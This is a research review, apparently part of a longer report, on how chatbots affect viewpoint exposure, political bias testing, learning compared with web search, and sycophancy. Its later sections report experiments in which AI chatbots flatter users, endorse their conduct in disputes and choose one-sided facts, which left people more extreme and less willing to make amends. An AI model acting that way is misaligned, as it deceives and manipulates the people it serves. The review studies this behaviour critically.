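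*Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) put a fixed set of 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the websites that ordinary users see. The chatbots relied heavily on a few familiar sites but also cited thousands of obscure ones. The 25 most cited sites received 23.8% of all citations. Of that group's citations, a third went to government sites, about 15% to Wikipedia and very few to news outlets. The chatbots cited 59% of all sites only once.

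AI wrote some of those obscure pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the text of about 19,000 cited pages through a detector, which classed about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true share could be higher, because the detector had missed nearly a third of the articles in a test set from sites reputed to publish AI-written content. Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit of retrieval could disappear if AI-generated text came to dominate the pages that models search.

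### Tests of political balance

OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models for political bias, and both have reasons to want good scores. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test as the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI".

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model looks for five faults:

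- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without good reason

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (extreme bias). The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on charged ones, especially charged liberal questions.

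OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. That percentage covers all responses, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. OpenAI's test also leaves out web search, where chatbots select much of their evidence.

Anthropic tests models for political bias by comparing their answers to opposite requests, such as one for an essay in favour of Democratic health policy and one for an essay in favour of Republican health policy. A model passes if it helps equally well with both. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports results for 1,350 such pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports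 scores of 95% and 96% for the newer Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. So many models now score close to the maximum that the test is no longer much use for judging which of them is more balanced.

The companies' models weren't tested under quite the same conditions, because Claude had a system prompt instructing it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. Anthropic checked this by also using GPT-5 as a grader, and the two agreed on 92% of individual pairs of answers. They sometimes disagreed because they applied different ideas of balance. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded neutral but hadn't done what the user asked.

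Ordinary users judge chatbots more harshly than either company's grading model does. In research reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. Users can mistake an unwelcome fact for bias, but a grading model can miss a slant that it shares with the model it is grading.

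In Anthropic's test, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers, the highest rate of any model. This result got less attention than others, but it is the most important one for viewpoint exposure. A chatbot that writes equally superb one-sided essays for Democrats and Republicans would get full marks for even-handedness, though each user would have read only one side. Users may have asked for that, but a high score doesn't mean that they are meeting arguments they disagree with.

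Academic benchmarks of Overton pluralism, such as Poole-Dayan and colleagues', come closer to this by measuring what share of the reasonable positions on a question an answer covers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as acceptable. If people hold five distinct positions on the minimum wage and an answer presents two of them, its coverage is 0.4, which is about the average for the models in that benchmark. The same model can score 95% for even-handedness and 0.4 for coverage, because even-handedness measures whether it treats two users alike, not how many of the positions each of them sees.

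### What should count as balance

People disagree about what counts as a balanced answer in these tests. The simplest standard, giving each side equal space, works reasonably well for questions like whether to raise the minimum wage to $15. It works badly for whether vaccines cause autism, because giving each side half the answer would mislead readers about the evidence.

A neutral model keeps its opinions to itself. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. This reduces the risk that a chatbot used by millions of people pushes them all in one direction. But a model that states no opinion can still be selective about which studies it mentions. OpenAI counts one-sided framing and selective evidence as bias, even when every fact is correct.

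Others would give each position as much weight as the evidence supports. This deals with the vaccine case, but someone has to judge the evidence, and critics of a chatbot's politics are unlikely to trust its developer to do that. Evidence also can't settle how many lost jobs would be too many to accept in exchange for better wages.

Covering every reasonable position has a similar difficulty, because people disagree about what is reasonable. Including every view that enough people hold would let in popular errors, while relying on experts could exclude a minority position that later turns out to be right.

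Both companies' principles combine several of these standards. Anthropic wants factual accuracy, and several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where there are multiple legitimate viewpoints. This seems sensible, since most political questions involve both facts and matters on which people can legitimately disagree. For example, a chatbot should use evidence to estimate how many jobs a wage rise would eliminate, but present a range of views on whether the rise is worth those losses.

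Scoring such a mixture is harder. Anthropic's grader checks whether the two answers in a pair offer similarly strong evidence. When the evidence favours one side, a model that represents it accurately will fail this check, while one that pads out the weaker case will pass. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and that other measures might give quite different results.

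### What users ask, read and believe

An audit can show how chatbots answer questions about climate policy, but the answers matter only if people ask similar questions. Allaham and Diakopoulos searched 11,185 English-language queries from users of AI search tools and found none about the environment except questions about the weather, so they took questions from a specialist climate chatbot whose users were mostly in France. Most audits also stop after one answer, whereas real users follow up, object and change the subject. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying logs of real conversations, for instance by comparing ChatGPT's answers with Google's results.

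Many users may pay little attention to the cited sources that audits measure. Yang looked at 1,534 cases in which users had picked the better of two answers that both cited news. They tended to choose the longer answer, and neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets made a detectable difference.

An audit also can't show what a person would have done without the chatbot. If an answer covers two of the five main positions on the minimum wage, someone who would otherwise have read nothing sees two more positions, but someone who would have opened four varied search results may see fewer. The audit scores the answer the same in both cases, and it can't show whether either person changed their mind.

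## Experiments comparing chatbots with web search

Experiments can provide the comparison with web search that audits lack. Researchers randomly assign people to use either a chatbot or a search engine, give everyone the same task, and compare what they do and learn. Some of these experiments found that chatbots made people's questions more one-sided or their knowledge shallower, while others found no difference.

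### Slanted questions

In the founding study, *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 people in the US to research a controversial topic and write a short essay about it. The topics were universal health care, student debt relief, and federal funding for sanctuary cities, which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. One group used a search page that listed articles, another used a chatbot that answered from the articles, and a third used the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 articles per topic. The chatbot ran on a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now very old.

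The researchers judged whether each query leaned towards the person's existing view, against it or neither way, then subtracted the percentage that leaned against from the percentage that leaned towards. A supporter of sanctuary cities who asks three questions about their benefits and two about their drawbacks would score 60% − 40% = 20%. The average score was about 1% with the search page, 15% with the plain chatbot and 16% with the chatbot that gave links. People made only three or four queries each, so a score of 15% amounts to about one extra supportive query for every two people.

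These extra queries didn't make the essays more one-sided. In all three groups, the share of sentences supporting the writer's original view exceeded the share opposing it by about 35 percentage points, and attitudes hardly moved. At the end, participants read two new articles, one on each side, and rated their agreement on a five-point scale. They agreed more with the article on their own side, by 1.8 and 1.9 points in the two chatbot groups but only 0.8 points in the search group. This result is harder to interpret, because each group had only about 40 people and participants hadn't rated similar articles before the search.

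Comparing queries also leaves out much of the selection that search users do. A person can search for "sanctuary cities funding" and then open only the articles they expect to like. In this experiment, search users opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. Chatbot users have no list to choose from, so they have to express more of their preference in the question. They can still skim answers, and they spent 117 seconds on those that agreed with them and 79 on those that didn't.

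In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 more people a chatbot that either supported or opposed their existing view. They instructed it to slant its answers, and it retrieved only neutral articles and articles on its own side. For a neutral comparison, they reused the results from the 75 chatbot users in the first experiment.

| | Supportive chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
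|---|---|---|---|
| Slant of queries towards the user's view | 43% | 16% | 12% |
| Slant of essay towards the user's view | 52% | 35% | 16% |
| Shift in attitude towards the user's own side (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The supportive chatbot had a large effect on what people asked next. One participant replied "Yeah, give me that information please" and requested the arguments in favour of sanctuary cities. Its effect on attitudes was much less certain, since the difference between the supportive and neutral groups just missed statistical significance. The opposing chatbot made essays more balanced but had little effect on the questions people asked. Because the neutral group came from the earlier experiment, the fairest comparison is between the two slanted chatbots.

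Users of the opposing chatbot noticed that it opposed their views, but users of the supportive chatbot did not rate it as significantly more biased than users of the neutral chatbot rated theirs. The second finding is a problem for Conlon and Schwardmann's reassuring model, in which people expect a chatbot to favor their views and discount what it tells them.

### The narrow search effect

A question can also get a one-sided answer from a tool that works well. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) argue that people phrase queries in the direction of their beliefs and that tools tuned for relevance answer exactly what people asked, so the answers support those beliefs. Unlike a filter bubble, this effect requires no information about the user. Leung and Urminsky tested the idea in 21 studies with 9,906 people.

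Someone who thinks coffee is good for them might search for "caffeine health benefits", while someone more suspicious might search for "caffeine health risks". Both would get relevant results, but would see mostly one side. To measure the effect, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for one of these queries or a balanced one. People then rated caffeine on a seven-point scale, where higher scores meant healthier. The average rating was 5.06 among those who had searched for benefits, 4.43 among those who had searched for both, and 3.51 among those who had searched for risks.

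To check whether the wording of the query influenced people by itself, the researchers showed another 251 people the same balanced results but told them they came from different queries. Their beliefs didn't differ by query, so the search results must have been responsible. The effect extended to behaviour. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who searched for benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

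To test chatbots, the researchers showed people answers that ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, had given to opposite queries. Beliefs about petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy each differed by about 0.5 SD depending on which answers people saw, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. With Google, the differences were 0.54 SD for petrol prices, 0.29 for crime and 1.39 for nuclear energy. The chatbot was therefore not consistently narrower or broader than search.

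These figures show what happens when two people make opposite searches, but most people don't search that way. When participants wrote their own queries, a rater judged that only 9% to 34% leaned in either direction, depending on the topic. The correlation between beliefs and queries was also weak, at 0.13 to 0.24 for the six topics the researchers chose. It rose to 0.34 when participants themselves picked a food or drink they were unsure about.

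To measure how much this matters in an ordinary search, researchers in another study asked 751 people what they believed about caffeine, then had some search with their own query and others with a balanced one. Among people who used their own query, someone who started one point more positive about caffeine than another person ended up 0.64 points more positive than that person. With the balanced query, the difference was 0.55 points. The slant of the query accounted for only about 0.05 of the 0.64, so people mostly kept their beliefs for other reasons. The effect of a single search is small, though it could add up over many searches.

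### Broader answers or better questions

Leung and Urminsky first tried getting users to correct the problem themselves. Prompting people to search a second time didn't help. Their final beliefs followed their initial ones at least as closely as after a single search. A more demanding exercise, in which people considered how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs, worked better. When people did this before searching for the benefits or risks of caffeine, the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.87 points, compared with 1.67 when they did it only afterwards.

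In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental ability. Half got an answer from a version instructed to be as relevant and accurate as possible. The other half got an answer of similar length from a version instructed to give a balanced view with several perspectives. People who saw the broader answer ended up more positive about ageing, with an average of 3.98 against 3.40. The two groups rated their answers as equally useful and relevant. Search engines that mixed broader results into the list also shifted beliefs without seeming less useful.

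The researchers conclude that changing the tool works better than relying on users. This is plausible, because a developer who broadens the answers also reaches people who don't adjust their questions. Most people don't know they have anything to correct. In the studies that asked, only 5% to 11% of participants said they had chosen their query to confirm what they already believed. Few people adjust their questions in more basic ways either. In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) had 937 US adults research an issue with GPT-4o, and only 19.1% tried even one of eight recommended strategies, such as asking the chatbot to adopt a persona.

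But Leung and Urminsky never tested the two approaches against each other. They judged the exercise by the gap between people with opposite queries, which it nearly halved, but judged the broader chatbot mainly by the change in average belief. We can't tell from a more positive average whether people became more accurate, or whether those who had disagreed moved closer together. People are also fairly willing to change their minds on the topics tested, and the researchers expect broader answers to have less effect where people have strong political reasons to resist them.

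### Depth of learning

People can read a balanced answer and still learn little from it. Melumad and Yun tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). In one of them, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, researched the subject with either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote the friend some advice (described in Hedrih, *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, 2026).

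Across the experiments, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time on research and felt they had learned less than people who used web search. The advice they wrote was shorter, less original and more alike from writer to writer. Earlier studies found the same kind of narrowing in creative work. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 readers who didn't know how the writers had done their research rated the chatbot users' advice as less helpful and were less willing to follow it.

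One possible reason is that ChatGPT gave people fewer or duller facts. To test this, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a summary. The people who got the summary still wrote poorer advice. Melumad, in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, attributes this to effort, since search users have to find, interpret and combine sources themselves. Adding live web links to the chatbot's summaries didn't help, because people who had read a summary weren't motivated to explore the sources. People in Sharma and colleagues' experiments also opened few sources, clicking on an average of 0.43 references per session.

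These results are stronger evidence about the advice people write than about what they know. Hedrih points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. A participant who had just read a fluent summary may have known a lot about tomatoes but seen little reason to write it all out.

### Political knowledge

Chatbots did better in a test of specific facts. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute with 1,147 UK residents. Participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again.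 The two topics they didn't research served as a comparison.

Researching the topics made people better at telling true statements from false ones, by 0.26 in the units of the researchers' statistical model. The benefit was 0.02 larger with chatbots than with search, with a plausible range from 0.09 smaller to 0.13 larger. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with about 20 for search users. Research also moved people towards progressive views on these topics, by about the same amount with either tool.

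The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that "chatbots left people better informed, not worse". The trial supports that conclusion well, but it is weaker evidence that chatbots and search are equally good. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance which differences would be small enough to ignore. To show that two tools are equivalent, the whole range of plausible differences should normally fall within those limits, but here it extended past them in both directions. Chatbots could be anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective.

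In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to support users' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed how well people distinguished true statements from false ones. This is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' study, in which the supportive chatbot mainly affected what people asked and wrote. A slanted chatbot can change which arguments a person repeats without making them believe a false statement about immigration numbers.

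In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey found a similar result in two nationally representative US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, and about as much as people who used Google. ChatGPT users also understood the material they had researched better than Google users did.

### What a null result with 194 people can rule out

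In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) expected chatbot users to do worse than search engine users. They gave 194 people either a search engine or a chatbot running gpt-5-mini, and assigned each person one of four debates: bottled water, social media, vegetarianism or school uniforms. Participants listed arguments for and against before and after their research, then explained their own position. The researchers counted new arguments and scored the explanations from 0 to 4 for coherence and for the perspectives they included.

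Search users listed an average of 2.58 new arguments, and chatbot users listed 2.77. Their critical reasoning scores were 2.85 and 2.82, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. About two thirds of each group kept the same attitude, and roughly one in six moved further in the direction they already leaned.

The paper's standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each average, show how large a difference could have escaped the study. For new arguments they were 0.19 and 0.23, and the standard error of the difference is

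√(0.19² + 0.23²) ≈ 0.30.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so the true difference plausibly lies between 0.4 fewer arguments with the chatbot and 0.8 more. This is good evidence that the chatbot doesn't cut learning by a third or a half, but a loss of 10% or a gain of 25% remains possible. For critical reasoning, the same calculation gives a range from about 0.3 points worse with the chatbot to 0.2 points better on the four-point scale.

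Yu and Karatoprak Ersen chose a sample size that gave them a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 SD, which is large for a choice between two ways of looking something up. A study of this size would detect a true difference of 0.2 SD only about one time in five.

The sample also limits how far the result applies, since 68% of participants lived in South Africa and most had a university degree. The debates were old, and many participants may already have known the main arguments.

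### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things.

| Study | Chatbot | Retrieval | Outcome | Chatbot compared with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-4 (2023) | Yes, from a fixed set of articles | Slant of queries | More slanted |
| | | | Attitudes and essays | No significant difference |
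| Melumad and Yun | ChatGPT, Google's AI Overview and others | In some experiments | Written advice | Shorter and less original |
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Mistral | No | Belief in true and false statements | No detectable difference |
| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | gpt-5-mini | None described | New arguments and critical reasoning | No significant difference |

The studies conflict over one-sidedness mostly because they measured different outcomes. Sharma and colleagues found a difference in queries but none in attitudes or essays, and the later studies that found no difference measured attitudes, knowledge and arguments. A slanted question does limited damage if the answer is balanced. The instructions may also matter, since participants in *Search or Chat?* had to list arguments on both sides before they started, which cued them to look for both.

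The conflict over depth is harder to resolve, because Melumad and Yun scored what people wrote, and so did Yu and Karatoprak Ersen. The time people spent on research may help explain it. AI users were quicker in Melumad and Yun's experiments, but in *Search or Chat?* they spent an average of 479 seconds with the tool, against 329 for search users. If shallow learning comes from reduced effort, the extra time could have made up for it. The chatbot users in the UK trial were quicker and still learned as much, but that trial tested whether people could recognise true statements, which takes less understanding than writing good advice. The effect on depth may also be too small for a study of 194 people to detect.

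Newer models may also give broader answers to slanted questions, which would fit the audits' finding that they make more varied claims. The evidence of slanted queries and narrow answers comes mostly from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the null results come from later models. However, the later studies also measured different outcomes, so we can't tell whether the newer models or the different measures explain the null results. Repeating Sharma and colleagues' first experiment with a current model would help, since even gpt-5-mini is now out of date.

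Of the factors that might explain the experiments' results, retrieval explains the least. People asked slanted questions even when a chatbot retrieved balanced sources, and they learned as many political facts from chatbots without retrieval as from a search engine. Retrieval probably matters more for recent events, which a model without it may have no information about.

All these experiments also treat chatbots and search as alternatives. Many search engines now put an AI summary above their links, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge, so a search group without AI represents an older way of using the web. The Washington Post experiment, which added AI answers to an existing search page, is closer to what people now see.

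## Experiments with agreeable and personalised chatbots

In Sharma and colleagues' study, a chatbot that supported people's views changed what they asked and wrote, but it wasn't clear whether it changed their attitudes. Larger experiments have since tested how agreeable chatbots affect people's politics, quarrels and decisions, and the results seem at first to conflict. In some, agreeable chatbots made people more extreme or surer that they were in the right. In another, people with opposing leanings ended up closer together after talking to a chatbot that mostly took their side.

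### Political attitudes

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and how certain they were, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and then rated both again. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the four versions of the conversation:

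- an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions
- a sycophantic chatbot with instructions to validate and affirm the person's view
- a disagreeable chatbot with instructions to question that view and open the person up to others
- a control chatbot that talked about owning cats and dogs

The second experiment used GPT-5 and three other issues: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

According to Iyer's *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (2025), the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These changes are small, but they followed a single short conversation. The ordinary chatbot had no significant effect, although the researchers had expected it to make attitudes more extreme too.

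According to the preprint's abstract, the disagreeable chatbot made people less extreme and less certain. Conlon and Schwardmann, summarising the same research a year later, say only that explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic models "sometimes" shifted attitudes. The claim that a disagreeable chatbot moderates people's views therefore deserves less confidence than the abstract suggests.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, separated the effect of the facts a sycophantic chatbot chooses from the effect of its validation. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or challenged the person's view, while others validated or disagreed without giving any. When the chatbots gave facts, people who had talked to a sycophantic one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who had talked to a disagreeable one. Without facts, there was no difference. Validation mainly affected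 how much people enjoyed the conversation. If a developer removed all the compliments from a chatbot, it could therefore still push people further in the direction they already lean by choosing facts that suit them.

### Quarrels with other people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of agreement, in which a chatbot tells users they behaved well. They first audited 11 models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

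On general advice questions, the human answers affirmed the person's action 39% of the time. The paper reports each model's difference from that rate, so "49% more often" probably means a gap of about 49 percentage points rather than a 49% relative increase. The rates also exclude answers that neither affirmed nor rejected the action. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 general questions, so most answers were excluded.

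Another part of the audit used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where voters had said the poster was in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. This selection meant that any disagreement with the voters counted as excessive affirmation, and the test could not detect a model that was too harsh on people who had behaved well. Still, 51% is far too high for a few debatable verdicts to explain.

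Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such answers. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the voters. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. All ratings used a seven-point scale.

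| | Imagined disputes | Real disputes |
|---|---|---|
| How far people felt they were in the right | 1.5 to 2.0 points higher after affirmation | 1.0 point higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 1.0 to 1.5 points lower | 0.5 points lower |

When participants in the study wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply changed the effect on people's judgement.

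The experiments had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took attempts at a neutral answer as approval. Without one, it is hard to tell whether the sycophantic chatbot, the disapproving one or both changed how people rated their own conduct. Suppose people who get no advice rate their conduct at 4 out of 7. If affirmation raised the rating to 4.5 and disapproval lowered it to 3.5, each chatbot would account for half of the 1-point gap. The gap would be the same if affirmation had no effect and disapproval lowered the rating to 3, but the experiments would then have found an effect of criticism rather than sycophancy.

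Some later evidence suggests that the harm from sycophancy is smaller when the alternative is a balanced answer instead of a critical one, and that disapproval explains part of the earlier result. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng and Lee, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with an impartial one in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because blaming someone is different from being unwilling to apologise.

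### Decisions that drew closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann studied what happens when people make decisions with an ordinary chatbot instead of alone. They took 30 decision tasks from other economists' research and gave ten to each of 1,510 US adults. In one task, people chose how much of $3 to send to a stranger, knowing that the amount would double but had a 10% chance of getting lost. In others, they invested money, estimated a tax bill, or rated a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

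Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending a lot or a little. They then made their decision in one of three conditions, and everyone experienced all three during the study. In the first, they had no chatbot. In the second, they talked for about three minutes with a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT. In the third, the same chatbot was also instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

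The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported the user's leaning and 38% opposed it. Yet people moved away from their initial leaning. Without a chatbot, the average choices of people leaning up and people leaning down were 1.03 SD apart. After the conversation, the first group chose 0.11 SD lower and the second 0.10 SD higher, which narrowed the gap by about a fifth. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, but it was at least marginally significant in only 10. Divergence was at least marginally significant in only one task, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee.

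Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would push people apart, and only 10.0% expected people to converge as much as they did or more. The experts made these predictions just after a question about whether the chatbot would be sycophantic, which may have made them more pessimistic.

With the extra instruction, 77% of the chatbot's arguments supported the user, and the convergence fell to 0.03 SD, which is not distinguishable from zero. Sycophancy therefore moved people's views apart, as the experts feared, but even this much sycophancy only offset whatever was bringing them together.

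The information the chatbot gave is the most likely explanation. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot were 0.12 SD more accurate. Choices also converged more in conversations where the chatbot stated more facts, and in tasks where it raised a larger share of opposing arguments. The balance of arguments predicted convergence better than the chatbot's agreeableness did, and flattery predicted it least. This matches Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, even though the two papers' main results point in opposite directions. However, Conlon and Schwardmann didn't vary the facts and the flattery separately, so their evidence on this point is only correlational.

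The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side, but nearly two in five of its arguments went against the user, so it could still raise points that someone deciding alone would have missed. Across the group, the views of opposing camps moved closer together. That is welcome on a question like how much tax someone owes, but less obviously so on how generous to be to a stranger.

### Explaining the disagreement

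| | Compared with | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot instructed to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | A chat about pets | No significant change in extremity | More extreme attitudes |
| Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving reply or chatbot | Not tested separately | People surer they were right and less willing to make amends |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot | Choices drew closer together | No detectable change |

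The choice of comparison group explains much of the difference between the quarrel and decision studies. Cheng and colleagues compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared having a chatbot with not having one. An agreeable chatbot can look harmful in the first design and helpful in the second. But this doesn't explain the political results, because Rathje and colleagues had a proper control group, who had conversations about pets, and their sycophantic chatbot still made attitudes more extreme.

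Differences in how sycophantic the chatbots were explain more of that conflict. Neither study found that an ordinary chatbot pushed people towards extremes. Ordinary chatbots may still do harm, since in Batista and Griffiths' number task the default chatbot inflated people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. Exaggerated sycophancy doesn't explain the results on quarrels, because the affirming chatbot in the live conversations endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial products do.

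Studies of chatbots instructed to agree still have conflicting results, possibly because some of the chatbots were more one-sided than others. In the decision experiment, nearly a quarter of even the more sycophantic chatbot's arguments supported the other side, and the political experiments suggest that one-sided facts cause most of the harm.

The subject may matter too. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer, so it isn't simply that attitudes behave differently from choices. But their tasks didn't include a dispute between political parties or a quarrel with a friend. Most Americans have already heard the main arguments about gun control, so a chatbot can tell them little that is new. In a quarrel, it has only the user's account and can't supply the facts that the other person would. With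 a tax schedule, it can work out the answer, which fits the discounting model's assumption that the chatbot knows something the user doesn't. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on questions tied to people's identities.

None of these experiments gave the same chatbot both kinds of question. An experiment that did so, included a group without a chatbot, and measured how one-sided the answers were could separate the remaining explanations.

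### What people want from a chatbot

If people prefer agreement, companies have a reason to supply it. Participants in the political experiments chose the sycophantic chatbots over the disagreeable ones. After discussing real conflicts, people were also about 13% more willing to return to the affirming chatbot than to the disapproving one, and trusted it more. But these comparisons show only that people prefer agreement to opposition, and a company could also offer a chatbot that does neither.

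Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people discuss a personal matter with three unlabelled chatbots in random order, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were more likely to say that their chatbot understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

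Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more sycophancy than ordinary chatbots already provide. On five-point scales, people rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference was only marginally significant. These tiny differences strongly suggest that extra flattery wouldn't win many users, but they are weak evidence that people dislike it.

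The two findings are consistent if people like a certain amount of agreement and current products provide about that much. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, with no significant trend since 2024. The setting may also matter, because someone trying to earn a bonus on a forecasting task has a reason to want criticism that someone upset about a friend may not have.

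As in Sharma and colleagues' study, people had trouble recognising one-sidedness when it favoured them. Rathje and colleagues found that people viewed the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Participants in the study of quarrels often called the affirming chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". The main evidence that users nonetheless allow for this bias is Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly. Regular users might have learned to do this, but they might also just be better at getting useful information from a chatbot. If users do miss the bias, it comes close to the hidden influence that some definitions count as manipulation.

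### Weeks of agreement

Real users return to the same chatbot many times, so small effects could build up. The models of delusional spiralling predict this build-up, at least within a long conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people in the US for three weeks. One group had no chatbot, and the others discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one.

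The experiment found little sign of a spiral. People with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views after conversations than people with the neutral one, and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. They also didn't rate themselves more favourably compared with the average person, whereas Rathje and colleagues had found that brief sycophantic conversations inflated people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. The choice of comparison may again be part of the reason, because a neutral chatbot does nothing to lower people's opinion of themselves. But the chatbots kept no memory between sessions and the topics were everyday ones, such as habits and careers, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone who spends months developing a private theory with a chatbot that remembers it.

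By the end of the experiment, people with the sycophantic chatbot were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people with the neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot group was also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people.

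In a separate experiment with 592 people, one sycophantic conversation made participants expect that someone they normally confide in would need more effort to understand them. It also made them feel they had already discussed the matter enough. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 SD.

Friends and relatives are among the people most likely to tell someone that they are wrong. If a chatbot makes conversations with them seem less necessary, it could narrow the range of views a person meets, even if it doesn't directly change any of that person's opinions. The three-week study found that people's total time with others held steady, but it didn't measure whether they had fewer of these conversations.

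### Chatbots that know the user

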